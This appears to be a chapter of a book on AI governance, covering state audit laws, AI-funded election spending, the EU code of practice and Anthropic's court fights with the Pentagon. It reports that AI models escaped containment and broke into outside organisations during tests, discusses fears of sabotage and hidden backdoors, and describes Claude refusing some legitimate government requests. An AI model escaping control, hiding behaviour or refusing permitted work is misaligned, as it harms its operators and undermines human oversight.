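Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. So the officials may have to judge the developer's conduct without some of the information the auditor saw.

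The auditor has a good deal of influence but almost no authority, because a bad report carries no automatic penalty. Only the attorney general, whom Illinois voters elect, can sue the developer, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court would then decide whether the developer had broken the law, and could disagree with the auditor.

It's also unclear who will do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain that the statute describes a profession that does not yet exist. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law. Safety researchers are the obvious recruits, but many of them have worked for the developers, want to work for them, or have friends there. The law requires the audit report to disclose the team's conflicts of interest, but disclosure will help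 readers only if some auditors have few conflicts.

California took a different approach in two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors of AI systems who assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, they must register with the Government Operations Agency before selling or conducting these audits. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register by supplying information about their services, standards and qualifications. The agency doesn't test their competence, and the public registry must include a statement that a listing is not an endorsement.

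The agency can investigate complaints against registered auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. It must first give an auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The state's accountancy board, not the agency, investigates complaints against licensed accountants.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job at the company they are auditing while the audit is under way. Earlier drafts would have stopped them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law does not. An auditor can therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, which is close to what Karpf feared would happen with the voluntary evaluators.

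The other law, SB 813, creates a more selective status. By 2028 the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity among the grounds for doing so. The agency's head answers to the governor, and the organisations send the legislature yearly reports.

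An earlier version would have given these powers to a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law gave them to an existing agency that is more clearly accountable to an elected official.

SB 813 also had an outside sponsor, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The Assembly approved the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the final version 37 to 0.

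The agency must then convene working groups on standards and criteria, and the law guarantees places in them for engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts". It lists consumer groups and labour organisations only among those the agency may consult as appropriate. People who might be harmed by an accident are therefore less assured of access than those who might cause or study one. The law sets only a minimum, so the agency could correct this by inviting other members.

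California will vet these organisations, but developers there do not have to hire them. Passing an audit does not protect a company from a lawsuit, although a court may treat the audit as relevant evidence. Illinois requires developers to use auditors, but nobody has vetted those auditors. California could fix its law by adding Illinois's requirement, and Illinois could fix its own by vetting auditors as California will.

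### Wiener and Bores run for Congress

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan on 23 June 2026. He campaigned for mandatory reporting, independent safety tests and a possible emergency shutdown of dangerous AI. He was the first target of Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, including OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

Other AI-funded groups soon opposed Leading the Future. Six days before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. By the end, AI committees had together spent more than $27 million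 on the race, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted. The loss is weak evidence that the industry beat AI safety, because the committees supporting Bores had spent well over twice as much as Leading the Future. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put in at least $10 million. Transformer notes that some people thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known.

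Wiener ran for Pelosi's San Francisco seat. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election, whatever their party. On election night in June, with about half the votes counted, Wiener had 41.3% and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had 28.6%, according to SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026). Both were Democrats, and Pelosi had endorsed Chan.

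Chan conceded on 4 November, when Wiener led her 55.5% to 44.5% with 57% of ballots counted, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*. In his victory statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), Wiener promised to make sure that "people — not massive corporations" decide what works for the country, including on AI.

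### What the results show about public support

Neither Wiener's win nor Bores's loss is good evidence of what voters think about AI, because people vote for a whole candidate and most are thinking about other issues. Supporters of AI regulation can still cite the first result, and its opponents the second.

A made-up election shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and 700 of them like a candidate's AI law. Only 100 people vote on that issue, and they are typical of the rest, so 70 choose him and 30 choose his opponent. The other 900 vote on housing, foreign policy or the candidates' characters, and 40% of them prefer him. His total is

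70 + 0.4 × 900 = 430.

He loses with 43% of the vote, although 70% of voters like his law. Now suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 voters like the law, but 60% of the 900 who vote on other issues support him. He gets 30 + 540 = 570 votes and wins, although most voters dislike his law.

The real races were at least as mixed as this. In San Francisco, the war in Gaza became a central issue, and Wiener was already known for his work on housing and transgender rights. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but when she endorsed Chan, she praised Chan's record on health care, education and labour, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. In Manhattan, Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with government contracts, and for taking donations from its employees. A voter persuaded by those advertisements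 may have had no objection to the RAISE Act.

Lasher's victory also gave the industry no clear permission to do as it liked. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies involved that he would not take direction from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

The polls on AI have faults too, but they at least measure opinion about AI. A referendum on a specific law would show voters' views more clearly than a poll or a congressional race, although the two sides would spend heavily on that too. Winning an election does give a politician the right to vote on laws. Wiener can properly support an AI bill even if most of his voters never thought about it, and they can remove him in two years if they dislike what he does.

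### Whether campaign money helps

Anthropic and its allies had a practical reason to spend. If Leading the Future had been the only large spender, legislators elsewhere might have concluded that writing an AI law would end their careers. Bores warned of this. In 2024 a cryptocurrency committee spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and Transformer suggests that Leading the Future hoped to make a similar example of Bores. Such a threat can influence people who aren't in the race, so opposing spending may leave legislators freer to follow their own judgement.

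This is a decent argument for spending in self-defence, but it doesn't make the resulting policy more democratic. An expensive contest between companies gives a few people a much larger say than everyone else. If two groups of wealthy donors cancel each other out, legislators will feel less pressure from either, but a resident who cares more about rents has nobody spending millions on her behalf.

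Anthropic's role is especially hard to judge. It helped a candidate who wanted to regulate it, which looks less selfish than paying to avoid regulation. But a company can also benefit from rules that it already mostly follows and its competitors don't. Voters could not tell from a television advertisement whether the money came from concern about catastrophe or from commercial interest, and the donors may have had both motives.

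An individual safety researcher may donate to a candidate within the same legal limits as any other citizen, but the experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden suggests that the other side's voters may then trust her less as an adviser. SB 1047 needed no such spending to pass both houses of California's legislature. Wiener now sits in the U.S. House, where a federal version would need the votes of about 217 other members, many of them from districts that AI committees have ignored.

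## The European code for general-purpose AI

California's legislators could read the duties in SB 53 before they voted, whereas Europe's voted for much shorter clauses on the same subject and left the details for later. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, provides for a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties. Thirteen unelected experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code over the following year.

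### What the Act says about a code

The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers passed the Act together. It places extra duties on developers whose models pose *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk in any model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

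The legislators had reason to keep these duties very general, since a precise testing method might have been out of date within a year. For many products, the EU relies on technical standards bodies to supply the detail, but these bodies work slowly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had not asked these bodies for a standard on these models when the experts finished the code.

Neither the Parliament's version of the bill nor the Council's mentioned a code. The idea apparently came from a paper that the French, German and Italian governments circulated in November 2023, in which they opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act in closed talks that left no public record. The Parliament and the Council then approved the final text, so elected politicians chose to delegate, but voters cannot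 find out why they chose to do it through a code.

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, part of the Commission, to encourage and facilitate the writing of a code. It lets the Office invite developers to take part, while civil society groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process". The code had to be ready by 2 May 2025, and if nobody produced an adequate one, the Commission could write common rules itself. The AI Office decided to have independent chairs and give experts the job of writing the text, neither of which is in the Act.

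### The thirteen drafters

The Office picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had put themselves forward. It looked for expertise and independence, and did not pay them. The first draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, lists them in four working groups:

| Subject of the group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
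| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures against those risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, is plainly a technical safety researcher. Bommasani and Reuel, both at Stanford, had worked on how to test AI models, so they are near the edge of the definition. Anderljung counts as a policy specialist because he worked on policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament (Werner, 2024, *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The three groups on systemic risk consisted mostly of computer scientists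 and AI governance specialists, and more than half of the 13 worked at institutions outside the EU.

The chairs had more freedom than the standards committees that write most European technical rules. Those committees have to reach consensus, but the chairs only had to consider what participants told them. They could keep a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did, but they could not give the code legal force.

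They also signed a declaration not to reveal details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. This weakens their accountability in Bovens's sense. A chair can explain what the published text means, but for five years she can't freely say who asked for a clause or why an alternative was rejected. Some secrecy protects companies' confidential information, but the declaration covers much more.

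### Four versions in eight months

Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Many represented organisations, while others came as individual experts. The AI Office opened participation to companies with existing or planned business in the EU, civil society groups with a presence there and a legitimate interest, and academics with relevant expertise. A separate consultation had drawn about 430 responses. After each draft, participants could comment at meetings or in writing, usually within about two weeks.

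| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures, with a list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

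In a box in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that some of the drafters' thoughts on the subject might belong in the Office's own guidelines. So officials and drafters did not always agree on where the drafters' job ended, and the officials said so publicly. The final text came out ten weeks after the legal deadline.

### One duty, from the Act to the code

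The Act requires a developer to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its model. It also calls for a code to cover the measures and procedures for managing these risks. It does not specify who inside the company should do this work, or whether anyone should check it.

The AI Office then assigned risk management inside companies to one of the four working groups. Officials had therefore decided, before the drafters wrote anything, that the code would deal with how companies organise themselves.

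The drafters' answer was Commitment 8 of the safety chapter. As the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, a company that signs must define four responsibilities and assign them to people:

- **Risk oversight**, or supervising how the company handles systemic risk.
- **Risk ownership**, or managing the risks themselves.
- **Support and monitoring**, or helping the people who manage the risks and watching how they do it.
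- **Risk assurance**, or checking whether all this works.

The company must describe the arrangement in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

Even this was not specific enough. The Commission's report, published in October 2026, focuses mainly on the four responsibilities because it finds that they need the most clarification. It interprets the wording using the usual methods of EU law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist.

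The legislators set the goal, and the drafters decided what a competent company would do to reach it. Requiring companies to assign responsibility for risks is sensible and doesn't need a vote of Parliament, since banks and airlines divide responsibility in much the same way and a company can still choose which of its people do what. Requiring a "healthy risk culture" is a bigger step, because a regulator could interpret the phrase to include much that no legislator had considered.

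### Approval in three weeks

The AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, each had to assess whether the code adequately covered the Act's duties. They published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the final text appeared and one day before the duties began to apply. Rejecting the code then would have left companies with legal duties and no agreed way to meet them.

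This is a little like 1975, when a federal committee adopted the Asilomar statement the day after the conference. But the officials who approved the European code had followed it for ten months, discussed the drafts with the chairs, and objected to parts of them. The member states had less influence than the AI Office because the Board's group on these models did not exist until late 2024 and national regulators were not yet operating.

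No elected body voted on the code. The European Parliament has no formal role in approving one, but its members met the chairs during every round, and the two who led its working group on the Act, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the result as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. If the code turns out badly, the drafters can say that officials approved it, the officials can say that independent experts wrote it, and both can say that companies signed it. The Commission has the weakest excuse, because it chose the drafters and accepted their work. The Parliament can question the Commission and can dismiss it by a two-thirds majority.

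### What signing changes

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must obey the Act, whether or not it signs the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. The AI Office can still find that a signatory broke the law. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, and can expect more questions.

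The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither is Meta. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

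Meta's refusal is good evidence that a company can say no, though not without consequences. The Commission could make those consequences more serious by giving the code "general validity" throughout the EU, which the Act allows under a procedure involving the member states. The Act does not specify what this would mean for companies that haven't signed, but one plausible reading is that following the code would become the only accepted way to comply. On that reading, the experts' text would bind Meta too, and the case for a vote in Parliament would be much stronger.

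### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could talk to developers but not punish them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, get access to models in order to evaluate them, and require a developer to correct a problem. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. At a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be

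0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

while SB 53 in California allows at most $1 million per violation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

The Commission used the first of them within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about 10 of the most advanced developers had received questions on safety and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną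 inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

Those two companies' models had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

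If the exemption does apply, the code can't override it, because the drafters could explain the Act's duties but not add to them. Only the Parliament and the Council can change the exemption, and if a company challenges the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice will decide what the exemption means. The dispute shows a limit on the drafters' power. It also shows that the Act may not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, as some people hoped it would.

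In November, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. Their demands, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), include full enforcement of the Act and the code, with market bans and fines if necessary. They also want the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. The letter is ordinary advocacy, which the Commission can ignore.

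### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out the rules. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. Each EU or European Economic Area country has one to three members, and at least 80% of members must come from these or closely associated countries. Members must not take instructions from anyone, and they publish their interests. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that they cannot work for or have a contract with a developer during their term.

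Technical safety researchers are well represented among the members, who include Bengio; Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research; and Adam Gleave, co-founder of the safety research group FAR.AI. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, as chair. Four of the code's drafters, Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and Castets-Renard, are also members. They know well what the code was supposed to achieve, but they may be slow to notice where it fails.

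The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It works as follows:

1. **Grounds.** The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.
2. **Vote.** A simple majority must approve the alert, which has to name a contact at the developer, state the relevant facts and give reasons.
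3. **Response.** The Commission, through the AI Office, may then demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. It may also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties with it.

The Commission makes every decision in the third step and can decide to do nothing. The panel also has a smaller power. If a third of its members agree (20 when all 60 seats are full), it may ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

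An alert would still be hard to ignore, because a commissioner who did nothing after 31 specialists warned her about a model would have to explain herself if the model later caused a disaster. This gives the panel considerable influence. Governments should want this kind of influence from their advisers, because a named official has to think about the warning and remains responsible.

The panel doesn't seem to have used this power yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, mentions no alert. It says that after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say how often their models had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. Although the panel helped choose the questions,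 the companies had to answer because the requests came from the Commission.

### Too close to the companies, or too hard on them

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that while experts were writing the code, industry groups mostly found it too restrictive, but civil society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Each side may be right about different clauses, so criticism from both doesn't prove that the code is balanced.

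The complaint about deference has a solid basis. In every round, developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while everyone else met the chairs at large online meetings where only a few people could speak. The Commission replied that developers are the code's "main addressees" and that it was making the workshop discussions transparent. The Act supports the first point, since it gives developers a larger part in drafting than anyone else. Developers also know best how their models work. But they have an interest in lenient rules, and a drafter needs someone else in the room to help distinguish technical knowledge from self-interest. Other participants could ask the chairs for a private meeting, though a small charity was less likely to have staff to send.

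The companies still have special access. Signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the code consistently. Discussions in groups like this will probably determine much of what the code means in practice.

Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act also has some merit. The Act does not mention risk owners or risk culture, and a company could read its duties under the Act without guessing that it needed either. The Commission can reply that the code is voluntary and that Meta may comply in some other way. That is a fair answer as long as the Commission accepts other ways in practice and does not always judge them against the code, which would make the code effectively mandatory.

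A third group of critics thinks the argument between experts and companies leaves out the people AI affects. Alrawi (2025) argues in *Regulating AI without the people*, written before the code was finished, that European policymakers listen to industry lobbyists and technical specialists on AI and sideline ordinary citizens. He begins with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. The tax authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused her of benefit fraud and ordered her to repay €30,000. He would require member states to hold citizens' assemblies or similar forums before they adopt national AI plans. Unver makes a related criticism in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, using Scharpf's terms. He thinks the Act may make AI safer, which would improve its output legitimacy, but gives citizens little input, because experts decide how much risk is acceptable as though that were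 a technical question.

Alrawi's example fits the code poorly, since a government's benefit system falls under other parts of the Act. He also gives little weight to the elected Parliament that helped write the law. But the rules for joining the code's working groups support his general point. A person in Manuputty's position, with no organisation and no technical expertise, had no obvious way to join. She would also find it hard to complain now. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on these models can file such complaints through another channel, and a developer's staff can report their employer anonymously.

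The Commission described the drafting as "inclusive and transparent". In their opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs invited written comments from participants and observers, and pointed all readers to a website with the text, answers to common questions and an explainer. These efforts made the drafting much easier to follow than that of Biden's order on AI. But citizens can read a decision on a website without having any part in it. In June 2026 the Commission appointed an Advisory Forum of academics, companies and civil society groups, which lets organised interests be heard more regularly.

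The absence of citizens matters most in deciding how much danger is acceptable. Under the safety chapter, signatories must set their own criteria for this and justify them. The legislature thus left the question to the code's drafters, who passed it to the companies. The AI Office can reject a company's answer, but has no figure from the legislature to compare it with. The Office expects to review the code at least every two years, so the next review is due by the summer of 2027. Before then, the Parliament could hold hearings on acceptable risk and report its conclusions to the Commission.

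## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Under Europe's code, AI developers choose how much danger they will accept, but officials can reject their choice. In the United States in 2026, Anthropic and the military fought over who decides what soldiers and spies may do with an AI model, a question Congress had not settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. They published their views on dangerous uses of AI and also wrote two of those views into the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude, the company's main product. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to national security, and two federal courts reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

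### The contract and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the later history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

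Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for other customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also allowed weapons development. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

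In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

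Anthropic's researchers know better than most officials how often Claude makes mistakes, so the argument about weapons depends largely on expertise. The argument about surveillance depends partly on the political judgement that Americans need more protection from their government than the law gives them. Many people with no technical training share that view, and some AI researchers don't.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies,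 or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

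At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He wrote that the President and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development had made nearly the same complaint about "unelected tech leaders", though its signatories wanted the companies to show more restraint.

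According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic received two formal notices on 4 March designating it a supply chain risk. One was under a 2010 defence procurement law and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

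### What Anthropic did and what the Pentagon feared

A company that objects to some uses of its product can argue against them in public, forbid them in a contract, train or build the product to refuse them, or secretly disable it after delivery. Secret sabotage takes away the customer's freedom to choose how to use the product, which public argument leaves intact.

Anthropic argued its case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject in February, but neither stopped the Pentagon from doing anything.

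The company also wrote its two limits into its contract terms. The Pentagon could refuse those terms, and had already been working under them. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing the terms. If a commander broke them, Anthropic could complain or sue, but it could not switch Claude off.

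It is less clear how far Anthropic trained its limits into Claude. The company trains its models to refuse some requests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. None of these requests, as described, was for an autonomous weapon or mass surveillance of Americans, but the refusals are still evidence that a model's training can interfere with government work.

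A limit trained into a model leaves the customer with less control than a limit in a contract. Officials can renegotiate a contract term, or break it and face the legal consequences. A soldier whose request Claude refuses cannot overrule the model, and may not learn of the limit until the task fails. Testing beforehand reduces the risk of discovering a limit this way but can't rule it out.

The Pentagon said it feared sabotage. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden "backdoors". The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do this. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It can make changes only by training a new model, which the Pentagon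 and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

In court the government stopped relying on the risk of interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. This is a reasonable worry about any model, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust in the company.

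Michael also wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a December 2025 meeting, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but if Michael's account is accurate, an Anthropic executive could have had to allow or refuse a military action while it was under way. That would be much closer to a veto than a fixed rule that commanders know in advance.

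Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a sensitive operation overseas. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted that the operation was lawful or only that Claude could do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

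### Judge Lin on retaliation

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She explained that to prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

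The case therefore depended on what the Pentagon would have done if Anthropic had refused the clause and kept quiet. The government insisted it would have seen the same risk. It had a good argument, because Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without penalty, and the designation came only after he refused the clause.

Lin was unconvinced. Officials had cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude while the same limits were in force, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as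 a concession that accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

The breadth of the penalties also counted against the government. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Agencies with no national security role also had to stop using Claude. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but she found no security reason for such broad measures.

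Lin also held that the 2010 law did not cover Anthropic. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and an American company that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin made her temporary order from March permanent and refused even a short delay, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

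### The D.C. Circuit on what the company does

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation, made under the 2018 law. In April it had refused to suspend that designation during the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports the court's reasoning that concern about judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict outweighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company.

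On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Neomi Rao joined, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. A Bloomberg Law report that PJ Media quotes wrongly credits Henderson with the majority opinion.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The law does not mention an adversary. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the sinister words around it, but the majority read it neutrally, as roughly to arrange, operate or control. On this reading, training Claude to refuse tasks, which Anthropic does openly, is manipulation.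 According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority also found the Pentagon's fear reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to engage. This seems to contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its terms by technical means, but both could be true if Lin meant models the Pentagon already had and Katsas meant models Anthropic had yet to train.

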